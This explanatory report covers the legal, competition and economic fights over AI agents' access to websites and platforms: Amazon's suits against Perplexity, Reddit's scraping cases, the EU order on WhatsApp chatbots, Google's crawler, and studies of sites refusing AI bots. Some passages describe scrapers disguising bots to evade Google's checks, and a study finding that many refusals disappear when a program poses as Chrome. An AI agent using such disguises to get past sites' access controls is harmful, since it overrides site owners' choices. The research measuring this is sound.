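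Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The appeals ruling depended on who connects to whom, so Amazon presumably wants to show that Perplexity's servers play a larger part than the judges believed. The trial court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

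Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The message that Amazon shows Muse's users also relies on contract law, citing the Conditions of Use. Contract law probably suits Amazon's grievance better. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* had already argued that the CFAA was not designed for violations of contract terms.

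Contract law helps Amazon most against its own customers, because they accepted its Conditions of Use. Amazon can cancel their orders or close their accounts if they send agents. But Amazon least wants to fight its customers, since punishing them for how they shop will drive some of them away.

Perplexity is a better target, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted the Conditions itself or induced Amazon's customers to break them. Under California law, the inducement claim requires proof that the defendant knew about the contract, acted intentionally to bring about a breach, and caused a breach and damage.

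Amazon should find knowledge easy to prove, because it told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Damage will be harder to prove, because the appeals judges have already found Amazon's evidence of lost goodwill thin. Amazon could point to the cost of detecting and blocking Comet, as it did for its CFAA claim.

An earlier case shows that a company can win on the hacking claim and still be liable for breaking a site's user agreement. hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn to sell analysis of employees. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA at the preliminary stage, because anyone could view the profiles without a password. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

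### Agents that run on their maker's computers

Unlike Comet's browser, Muse's runs in the cloud, so a machine that Meta controls connects to the shop's servers. That may matter a great deal in court, because step 4 of the judges' reasoning doesn't hold for Muse. Meta could reply that the user is still the one shopping, on a rented computer, and a court might accept that. But *Power Ventures* fits Muse much better than it fits Comet, and Amazon has already told Meta to stay out.

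In 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed orders on Amazon through accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land. That design would be even harder to defend, because the customer never signed in to Amazon, so Perplexity couldn't easily say that the customer was the one accessing the site.

| Type of agent | Whose computer connects to the site | Likely position of its maker under the CFAA, in the Ninth Circuit |
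|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the user's browser (Comet) | The user's | Probably not liable |
| Cloud browser signed in as the user (Muse) | The maker's | Undecided, but *Power Ventures* favours a site that has told the maker to stop |
| Buyer with its own account at the shop ("Buy with Pro") | Presumably the maker's | At risk once the site has told the maker to stop |
| Crawler reading public pages | The maker's | Probably not liable, because the pages need no login |

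The same task, for the same user, can therefore be lawful or risky depending on where the software runs, even though the shop's complaints about lost advertising or wrong purchases are much the same in each case. This also gives AI companies a reason to put their agents on users' own machines, where sites find them hardest to detect. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may give AI developers some protection, but only a developer whose product works like Comet can rely on it with much confidence.

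### What Reddit sues over instead

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 without using the CFAA. It accuses the company of breaking Reddit's user agreement, profiting unfairly from its data, and trespassing on its servers. The case concerns bulk copying, not an agent acting for a Reddit user, but Reddit is making the kinds of claim that the Ninth Circuit left open to Amazon.

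Reddit didn't sue for copyright infringement, probably because it couldn't. Its users own the copyright in their posts, and Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence to them. Under US law, only an owner or an exclusive licensee can sue over copying.

That also weakens the contract claim. In May 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, partly because X was using its terms of service to claim copyright-like control over posts that its users own. Anthropic can make a similar argument against Reddit. Meta lost another case against Bright Data that year because its terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. Terms of service are therefore easier to enforce against an agent inside a customer's account, where someone has accepted them, than against a crawler that never signs in.

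In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that supply scraped data or the means to collect it, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a federal court in New York. According to the complaint, the suppliers couldn't easily get past Reddit's own defences, so they took Reddit posts from Google's results pages, disguising their bots to avoid Google's checks. Reddit says it published a test post as a trap, which only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours.

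The main claim in this suit is under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Anyone harmed by the bypass can sue, so Reddit doesn't need to own the posts. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act, so a scraper that got past a barrier 100,000 times could owe at least $20 million.

The barrier has to be one that a crawler must bypass, and a robots.txt file almost certainly isn't, because a crawler can ignore it. Reddit has a further difficulty because the barrier it relies on belongs to Google. SerpApi and the others can argue that this barrier protects Google's results pages from automated traffic and has little to do with the copyrights of Reddit or its users.

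Amazon could try a version of this claim against an agent that gets around its blocks, because product photographs and descriptions are copyrighted. The claim looks weaker than in Reddit's case, because the customer is allowed to view those pages anyway, and an agent that reads a price and clicks a button copies very little that copyright protects.

### Rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has broader wording than the CFAA. It covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access or to enable it. A company that builds an agent might find it harder to avoid liability under "enable" than under the CFAA's "accesses". The access must still be unauthorised, and a court would have to decide whether a customer's own login becomes unauthorised when software uses it.

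In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that EU database law doesn't stop the owner of an unprotected database from limiting its use by contract. The case concerned a price-comparison site that had copied Ryanair's flight data after ticking a box to accept the airline's terms. An airline can therefore prohibit agents in its terms, subject to national contract law.

EU banks have much less freedom to refuse. Under the 2015 payment services directive, a bank has to let a licensed company read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer consents, and the bank can't require a contract with the company first. It may refuse only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. An AI company that has such a licence, or has a partner with one, could therefore build an agent that an EU bank has to admit. An unlicensed agent that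 signs in with the customer's password has no such right.

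## When does shutting out rival assistants break competition law?

Most companies are free to refuse to deal with an AI agent for any reason or none. A company that dominates its market has less freedom. It may break competition law if it shuts out a rival's product to favour its own, even where the rival has no claim under contract or hacking law.

### The test for a dominant company

In the European Union, the rule is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, explain how the EU's competition enforcer reads it, though courts don't have to agree. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026) sets out the Commission's test in three steps:

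1. The Commission decides whether the company is dominant. This is generally unlikely if its market share is below 40%, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026), but the Commission doesn't rule it out, especially for digital platforms.
2. It decides whether the company's conduct distorts competition. Growing large by making a better product does not count.
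3. The company can then try to justify its conduct, for example by showing that it was necessary or that consumers gained from it.

For a refusal to deal, the second step is the hardest. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's highest court held that a refusal is abusive only if the newcomer can't do business without the access.

In 2025, the same court made it easier to prove that some platforms break competition law by refusing access. The Italian energy company Enel had asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding electric car charging stations, work with Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google declined, partly because it had no template for that kind of app, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*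 (2025), a refusal can be abusive even if the app could survive without the platform, as long as the owner built the platform for other companies to use, access would make the app more attractive to consumers, and the refusal hinders competition.

Google could still have refused if a new template would have endangered the platform's security or integrity, or if building one was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build the template within a reasonable time, and it could charge for it. The price should take account of the app developer's needs, the cost of the work and the owner's right to benefit from its platform.

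American law gives dominant companies more freedom than European law does. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that even a monopolist can generally choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains was held liable after ending a joint ski pass that it had long sold with the owner of the fourth. In America, as in Europe, ending an existing arrangement is therefore riskier than never starting one.

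### How Meta closed WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT as a contact in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. The WhatsApp Business API, which businesses such as hotels use to send booking confirmations, carried messages between users and OpenAI. Perplexity, Microsoft and smaller companies such as Luzia and Poke offered assistants the same way. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, is part of the app.

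On 15 October 2025, Meta published new terms that barred AI companies from offering general-purpose assistants through the WhatsApp API from 15 January 2026. The terms still allowed a business such as a hotel to use AI to answer its guests. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026).

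Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than competing services, and it added the new terms to that case in November. On 24 December it announced an order suspending the terms in Italy while it investigated, because they might cause "serious and irreparable harm" to competition (Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025)).

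The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy. In February it told Meta that the ban appeared to break the law.

### How a fee can work like a ban

Meta responded by charging AI companies for access. In Italy, the fee was about $0.0691 per reply from 16 February. On 4 March, Meta announced that it would readmit rivals across the rest of the area for 12 months, for a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country, according to Dataconomy.

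If an assistant sends a user 10 messages a day, or 300 a month, the company behind it would owe Meta between €14.70 and €39.69 a month for that user. For 100,000 such users, it would owe between about €1.5 million and €4 million a month. Meta charged for each message, so an answer split into three short messages cost three times as much.

Most people use chatbots for free. If a chatbot company earned €2 a month from an average user and spent €0.50 on running the model (invented figures), it could pay Meta at most €1.50, or half a cent per message, about a tenth of Meta's lowest rate. At the actual rates, the company would lose money on each new user, so it would do better to stay away. Meta AI doesn't face this problem because any fee it owed would stay within Meta. The same is true of Grok on X.

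The Commission reached the same conclusion in April. It told Meta that the fee was "in effect equivalent" to the ban, and it extended its case to Italy (European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026)). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, later said that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). She didn't say how much competitors earn per message, so her remarks don't show how far the fee exceeded a price they could sustain.

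Not every fee works like a ban. Poke said it was open to "reasonable" charges and would prefer to pay per user, according to *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026). A per-user charge would make the bill predictable and would not charge an assistant more for long conversations.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging apps and to be abusing that position by closing infrastructure that it had built for others and previously kept open to them. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029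 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

This was only the Commission's second such interim order under its current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera argued that it was urgent because AI markets are developing so fast that rivals might have to leave before the investigation ended, causing harm that could be almost impossible to repair.

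Italy closed its own case the day before the order because the Commission had taken it over (Armellini (2026), in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). Meta had already stopped charging in the area on 13 May, but Poke announced its return only after the order made free access compulsory.

Outside Europe, a rival's access depends on whether local law requires Meta to allow it, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026, last updated on 15 October).

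| Where the WhatsApp user is | General-purpose assistants from other companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Allowed, free since 13 May |
| Türkiye | Allowed, free since 15 October |
| Brazil | Allowed since 11 March, with a charge for each message |
| Everywhere else | Not allowed |

The maker of an AI assistant therefore can't offer the same WhatsApp service worldwide. It can serve a user in Lisbon without paying, has to pay for each message to a user in São Paulo, and can't serve a user in New York at all.

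### Will the order survive?

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order. Meta can cite the IMS Health case as a precedent. In 2001 the Commission issued an interim order against IMS Health, a data company, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* (2026). The court suspended the order within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

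The order rests on how things appear "at first sight", so the Commission needs stronger proof to win the main case, and lawyers disagree about what it has to prove. Steptoe thinks one decisive question will be whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. If the Commission must show that they need it, Meta has a good chance, at least against OpenAI, since anyone can open ChatGPT's own app. A little-known newcomer would find WhatsApp much harder to replace.

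By contrast, Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the Android Auto ruling settles the matter, because Meta clearly built the Business API for other companies to use. This seems the better reading. A driver could use JuicePass on a phone without Android Auto, much as a WhatsApp user can switch to ChatGPT's app, and the court still held that refusing access could be abusive. Meta could reply that it built the API for shops and airlines to talk to their customers, not to distribute chatbots, but its terms placed no limit on chatbots before October 2025.

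Meta's complaint about the price is more persuasive. After the order, it said the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In April, a spokesman had given the example of a small French bakery that pays to take croissant orders and so ends up paying OpenAI's bill too (Newswav, *EU warns Meta WhatsApp AI fee breaches antitrust rules, orders rollback*).

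The bakery example was weak in April, when businesses seem to have paid only for notices and other template messages, not for ordinary replies to customers. It became stronger on 1 October, when Meta resumed charging for those replies. The bakery may now pay to answer a customer whom OpenAI can answer for free. But the order also helps small companies, which could least afford the fee.

### Google's crawler

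Google's case is almost the reverse of Meta's. Other companies complain that Google's strength in search gives its AI products access to their websites on terms that no rival can match. A site that wants to stay in Google's search results has to allow Googlebot, which also collects pages for Google's AI features.

Cloudflare, which handles crawler traffic to the sites that use its network, estimates that Google's crawler reaches 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI's and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft's. Cloudflare has campaigned for regulators to make Google split its crawler in two, so it has an interest in showing a large gap.

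The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from sites refusing Google's rivals. Many sites block OpenAI's training crawler. But few want to block Microsoft's Bingbot, which serves both search and AI as Google's crawler does, and its reach is still smaller than OpenAI's. Most of Google's lead over Microsoft must therefore have another cause, probably that Google crawls more for its much larger search engine.

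Google answers that sites already have ways to refuse. A site can add a rule for "Google-Extended" to its robots.txt file, which tells Google not to train its Gemini models on the site's pages, but that rule does not cover the AI summaries in search results. For a long time, a site could keep out of those summaries only by using the settings that limit search previews, which also remove the text from its ordinary search listing and probably reduce its clicks. Cloudflare's "Accountable" label is supposed to require a way to opt out of AI summaries. Google received the label in September 2026, so Cloudflare evidently accepted what Google offered or promised.

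Regulators have approached the problem differently in each place:

- **European Union.** In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers or gives itself privileged access to their content, according to JD Supra's *Antitrust Authorities Target Both Exploitative And Exclusionary Abuses Of Dominance*. Google said that the case risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market.
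- **United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets it set rules for the company. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries and still appear in search. Google said it was exploring such a control but warned against anything that would break up search results in a confusing way.
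- **United States.** The Justice Department asked for a publisher opt-out from AI training as part of the remedy in its search monopoly case. Judge Amit Mehta left it out of his September 2025 decision.

The EU investigation covers two kinds of harm. If publishers have to let Google use their articles in AI summaries to stay in its search results, Google may be exploiting them, which the law can forbid even if no competitor is harmed. If OpenAI has to pay for text that Google gets as a by-product of search, Google may also be excluding a rival. But Google pays Reddit about as much as OpenAI does, so the exclusion argument is stronger for the many sites that have not licensed their text to anyone.

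An opt-out would also leave sites relying on Google to respect their choice, because Googlebot would still collect the page. If Google used a separate crawler for AI, a site or its content delivery network could block it and check in the logs that the block worked. But sites would have to serve more crawling, and they would still have to trust Google not to use its search copy for AI.

### Security and the incentive to build

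The main objection to forced access is that it discourages companies from building open platforms. Meta is in legal trouble partly because it let chatbots onto its platform. Steptoe notes that withdrawing access can more easily amount to an abuse than refusing it from the start. The next owner of a popular app could reasonably decide never to open an API, or to open one with a long list of forbidden uses.

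Amazon never invited outside shopping agents into its customers' accounts, so the Android Auto ruling would help Perplexity or Meta less in a case against Amazon. SAP built its APIs for other companies' software, so its position would be closer to WhatsApp's if a court found it dominant. Oddly, the more open company would face the greater legal risk.

The EU court decided that the incentive to invest doesn't justify a stricter test for platforms that owners built for others to use, presumably because an owner that opens a platform expects to gain from other people's apps and may charge for access. That reasoning is less convincing for WhatsApp while the interim order lasts, since Meta may have to carry rivals' messages for free for three years. A modest fee, reviewed by the Commission, would have protected rivals almost as well and given Meta less reason to object.

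The strength of the security objection depends on the platform. It is weak on WhatsApp, because the chatbots had already used the same API for months without Meta having to build anything new. The Commission's decision, published in full in October, rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified excluding the chatbots, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

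Phones are a harder case because an assistant with deep access to a phone can potentially read messages or operate other apps. A careless or malicious one could therefore do far more damage than a chatbot that only answers what a user types. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android features that its own assistant has, mostly by 1 August 2027 (Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* (2026)). The order was made under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets fixed duties for the largest platforms.

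## Who can still build a capable agent, and do the largest AI companies gain?

The European Commission has ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival assistants and Google to do the same with Android. Hardly any other platform is under such an order. Elsewhere, an AI company has to pay for access, negotiate it, prove its identity or avoid detection, and some companies can do these things much more easily than others.

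### Four builders of the same agent

Suppose four kinds of builder want to make the same agent, which researches a question and then books or buys something. A frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains its own models and runs crawlers that site owners can identify by name. A platform-owned lab does the same, but its owner also has a platform. Google has its search engine, Meta has WhatsApp, and SpaceXAI shares an owner with X. A start-up usually rents a model from one of these labs. An open-source or academic project publishes software that anyone can run, often with an open-weight model, which others can download.

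| | Frontier lab | Platform-owned lab | Start-up | Open-source or academic project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for training | Own crawler, licences | Own crawler, licences, data from its own platform | Rarely needs any, because it rents a model | Free datasets, open-weight models |
| Ordinary web pages | Recognised bots, which most sites admit | The same, and Google's search crawler gets furthest | Its own little-known bot, or results from a search company | A bot that can't prove who runs it |
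| A million X posts a month | $5,000 or an Enterprise contract | The same, though SpaceXAI's fee stays within its group | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Reddit posts | A licence (about $70 million a year for OpenAI) | A licence (about $60 million a year for Google) | Price on application | Free for approved academic research |
| A customer's Amazon account | Amazon refuses, or plans to | Amazon refuses | Amazon refuses if it detects the agent | Amazon refuses if it detects the agent |

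Money helps developers get access to Reddit the most, since Reddit sells a few large contracts, and to Amazon accounts the least, since those aren't for sale. X charges everyone the same list price, but its rebate in AI credit is worth most to developers who use Grok.

### Paying for pages, with and without storage

Suppose a start-up has 1,000 users who each ask 10 questions a day. If its agent reads 30 pages for each question at two cents a page, the pages cost $6,000 a day. These volumes are invented for illustration.

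1,000 users × 10 questions × 30 pages × 30 days = 9 million pages a month

At two cents a page, the bill is $180,000 a month, which is $180 per user, or 60 cents per question. A $20 subscription would cover a little over three days of use. If a page is about 2,000 tokens long, using Grok 4.7 to read the 30 pages for a question would cost about 12 cents, one fifth of the price of the pages.

The bill falls if the start-up may store pages and use them again for other users. Suppose all the questions draw on a pool of one million pages, each equally likely to come up, and a firm pays for a page at most once a day. The share of the pool that it has to buy on a given day is

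1 − e^(−page reads per day ÷ pages in the pool)

| Users | Monthly bill without storage | Monthly bill with one-day storage | Cost per question with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $180,000 | $156,000 | 52 cents |
| 10,000 | $1.8 million | $570,000 | 19 cents |
| 100,000 | $18 million | $600,000 | 2 cents |
| 1 million | $180 million | $600,000 | 0.2 cents |

The start-up saves only 14%, because two of its users rarely need the same page on the same day. When a firm has 100,000 users, somebody needs almost every page every day, so the firm buys the whole pool once a day and further users add nothing to its bill.

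Real users concentrate on popular pages, so a small firm would save more than this. The pool would also grow with the number of users, so the largest firm would save less. A gap would remain, and its size depends heavily on how long pages can be stored. If the start-up could keep each page for a week, its bill would drop to about $75,000. A week-old copy would be fine for a guide to Lisbon, but not for a list of rooms available tonight.

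Per-page prices make it cheaper to start. A firm that answers 100 questions in its first month would owe $60, whereas a flat licence costs the same for one user as for a billion. But as a small firm grows, its bill rises with every question, while a large firm's barely rises. Charging for each use of a page in an answer, as Ceramic.ai does, would remove most of the large firm's advantage. At a tenth of a cent per use, an answer based on 30 pages would cost any firm three cents.

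Bandara and colleagues go further and reject universal pay-per-query charges. They propose that an agent should pay whatever the person it represents would pay, with a speed-limited free tier. The start-up would then pay nothing for pages that its users could read for free, and big firms would gain little from storage.

Very few sites charge agents today, so the $180,000 bill is only a future possibility. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray tested how 4,705 leading sites treat visitors with AI names (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Sites refused the name ChatGPT-User about a fifth of the time, and 3.9% of all refusals of AI names included a request for payment. That suggests under 1% of leading sites ask agents to pay. If the start-up spread its reading evenly across leading sites, its bill would be about $1,500 a month. For now, being refused is a bigger risk to the start-up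 than being charged.

### Did the model fail, or did the site refuse it?

An agent that returns no answer may have misread a page, or the site may have blocked it. Most tests of web agents report a single success rate that doesn't separate these two causes of failure.

WebVoyager, a widely used test of web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. It leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, according to *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), so a good score is almost no evidence that an agent can use a bank's website. *BrowserArena* instead used 109 tasks collected from ordinary users, and CAPTCHAs were one of the three recurring problems it identified, though the models it tested are now old.

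Some WebVoyager sites, including Amazon, have since added bot checks. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 published results on the test. Three counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and the other eight didn't report how they handled CAPTCHAs. The paper sets common rules, under which a person may solve CAPTCHAs and the agent may try again after an outage. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent, completed 68.6% of tasks under these rules, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com. Because the rules remove most of the effect of sites blocking agents, Operator itself probably caused most of its failures on Booking.com, though newer models are much better.

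*WebFovea* (2026), which describes a newer agent, sorts the results of 100 live-site tasks by cause. The categories overlap slightly.

| Best result across all runs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 55 |
| Site unreachable from the developers' network | 16 |
| Reference answer out of date or defined differently | 13 |
| CAPTCHA, or a page design the agent couldn't handle | 6 |
| Missing skill, such as reading a dense chart | About 4 |
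| Wrong decision | 3 |

Unreachable sites outnumber the agent's own errors by about two to one, but that ratio exaggerates the role of refusals. Some of those sites may have been down or cut off by a network fault. The table also counts the best of several runs, which removes mistakes the agent makes in some runs but not others, while sites it can never reach remain.

Studies that only request pages, without any task, give a cleaner measure of refusals. Chen and colleagues requested each page from one university network, first as Chrome and then, within a minute or two, under 15 other identities. They counted a refusal only if the site had served the page to Chrome.

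| Name the visitor gave | Leading sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages a user asks for) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages a user asks for) | 21.2% |
| python-requests (a common programming tool) | 23.1% |
| CCBot (collects pages for the free Common Crawl dataset) | 25.3% |
| GPTBot (collects training text) | 26.2% |
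| ClaudeBot (collects training text) | 27.8% |

Sites refuse obvious automation of any kind, since the programming tool did about as badly as the AI names. But all these visitors were impostors. Chen and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, so a site that checks internet addresses could tell that the visitor wasn't really Claude.

Chen and colleagues therefore asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 of the pages that had refused the fake one, and it retrieved 77% of them. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or an opt-out, and sites blocked it on 2%. If the 77% success rate holds across all the sites that refused the fake, the real fetcher would miss about 4% of leading sites from this group, while an honest copy that sites can't verify would miss about 18%. The test covered only one company's fetcher, so the gap for OpenAI or Google could be larger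 or smaller.

When a site refuses access to an AI model, the model's answer is nearly always worse. Chen and colleagues gave six open-weight models either a site's refusal page or the normal page and compared their answers. The refusal materially changed the answer on almost every page, even after allowing for how much answers differ between two ordinary copies of the same page.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages in the same month with a simple program that generally obeyed robots.txt. Sites answered 21.5% of the requests with a refusal code. They reported success for another 60.2%, but about a fifth of those pages lacked their main content, often because the text appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts. So the program got a usable page less than half the time. Some of the other failures were dead links, which would not have worked for a person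 either.

A full browser received a success code for 43.5% of the pages that had refused Zhang's simple program, though it did not always get the content. It took a median of 19.7 seconds a page, compared with 1.6 for the simple program. At that speed, reading 30 pages one after another takes about ten minutes instead of less than one. An agent can open many browsers at once, but the start-up then has to pay for the extra computing.

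No AI company appears to publish how many of its users' tasks fail because a site refuses the agent. The closest figure is the share of AI-bot requests that receive a "403 Forbidden" response from sites on Cloudflare. TechnologyChecker reports that this share rose from 5.98% in the third quarter of 2025 to 13.47% a year later, and SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) puts it at 17.3% in October and 13.0% in November. The figure shows that sites refuse more often, but not how many tasks fail, because it covers AI bots and crawlers together (Cloudflare, 2026) and a single training crawler that keeps retrying can receive thousands of refusals without affecting any user.

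### Training data: many rivals, so far

The usual argument that licensing favours large companies starts with training data. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that a company has to compete for data before it can compete in AI models. The company with the best data then attracts more users, which widens its lead. Another ProMarket article, which warns about "data moats", points out that start-ups can't bid for a nine-figure licence or offer publishers early access to advanced AI tools as part of the deal.

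When an AI company pays a publisher partly in software credit, as OpenAI does with News Corp, the publisher can become tied to that company. Switching to another supplier becomes more expensive as the publisher builds the software into its own systems, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025). The paper collects 78 data deals and describes the market as relatively concentrated.

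Platform-owned labs have a further advantage. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that a company gains more from having four sources of data together than it would from each separately, because they reinforce one another. The sources are the company's own platform, licences, the public web, and text that AI systems generate.

Builders who obey robots.txt and can't afford licences also get worse text. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) studied 9,611 news and media publishers. Among those with a high rating for factual reporting, 47% restrict at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those with a low rating. A free dataset that respects these choices therefore overrepresents unreliable outlets. This hurts academic projects most, because they depend on such datasets, while OpenAI can buy some of the missing articles.

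Data licences don't yet seem to be keeping competitors out, since many new developers have entered the market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best model at a given price rose from two to eight, and a model usually stays in that group for only a few months. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) concludes that data isn't currently a barrier, because developers can buy it or use open sources. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) adds that open-weight models let developers build useful products without a huge private store of data.

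Licences are also cheap next to the other costs of a leading model. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, several thousand times what Google reportedly pays Reddit each year. A company that can afford enough chips to compete with them can afford to license text. *Competition in GenAI*, from the European think tank cep, also names computing power as the main bottleneck and reports that concern about training data has grown only moderately. Most licences are non-exclusive, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so several developers can get access to the same archive.

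The OECD's count doesn't show what will happen next. Many of the 47 developers presumably trained on pages that they or others had collected before sites began to close, and a developer that starts in 2028 will find fewer pages open. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition so far but expect that economies of scale may concentrate the industry later. Their forecast is reasonable, but the data so far are evidence against the stronger claim that licences have already shut rivals out.

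### Search: recognised names and old copies

Large companies' advantage is better documented in search. A recognised AI company can publish its servers' addresses so that sites can verify its visits. An open-source agent can't do this, because each user runs it from a different address. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals their simple program received under an AI name disappeared when it identified itself as Chrome, so a small builder who labels an agent honestly loses access to pages it could get by posing as a browser.

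Google has the strongest position, since few sites will risk their place in its search results by blocking its crawler. Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many of its customers blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot.

Companies that crawled early also have copies of now-closed pages that newcomers can't collect. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers took test websites offline or added a robots.txt file that barred every bot. Twelve of 18 chatbots still gave out the sites' content, perhaps because they had indexed it earlier. An early crawler's advantage fades for prices and news, which soon go out of date, but could last for years for a repair manual.

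Being well known also has a drawback. StackFox (2026) found in February that, among sites with rules for AI bots, 62% blocked at least one of OpenAI's, 57% one of Anthropic's and 45% one of Meta's. StackFox thinks that sites block the best-known names first. That would help explain why, in Chen and colleagues' test, sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot only 0.9% of the time, compared with 27% for ChatGPT-User. This is surprising, since Cloudflare says it blocks unverified bots by default. Its detection may have missed the bot because it was slow and unfamiliar. Sites behind Akamai, a competing network, refused the unknown bot 32% of the time.

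A small builder could therefore do reasonably well under an honest new name, at least until site owners hear of it. It would also meet fewer refusals on less popular sites. Chen and colleagues sampled sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, and found that 8% to 11% refused the named bots that fetch pages for users, while about 20% refused training crawlers.

New search companies can also grow quickly. Parallel, a start-up that sells web search to AI developers, made 0.3% of AI-bot requests on Cloudflare's network in July and 6.5% in November, when its crawler ranked seventh, according to SEOmator. These figures are for requests and don't show how many pages Parallel obtained. Other start-ups can buy results from such a company instead of crawling the web themselves, but they then depend on a supplier that has to get past the same blocks.

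Academic researchers face more blocking than the blocks on named AI agents suggest, because sites also turn away automated browsers that don't mention AI. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 sites with four browser set-ups and were blocked on 7% to 15% of them. They attribute 82% of these blocks to bot detection. Which sites block depends on the network company they use, so researchers can't correct for it by choosing a different mix of popular and obscure sites. Of the web-measurement papers they surveyed, 83% don't report how many sites blocked the study.

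The evidence that recognised companies get more pages is direct, but it comes from one study of one company's fetcher. The arithmetic behind the claim that per-use prices help small firms is sound, but almost no sales data supports it because so few AI companies have paid by the page.

### Users' accounts: size helps least

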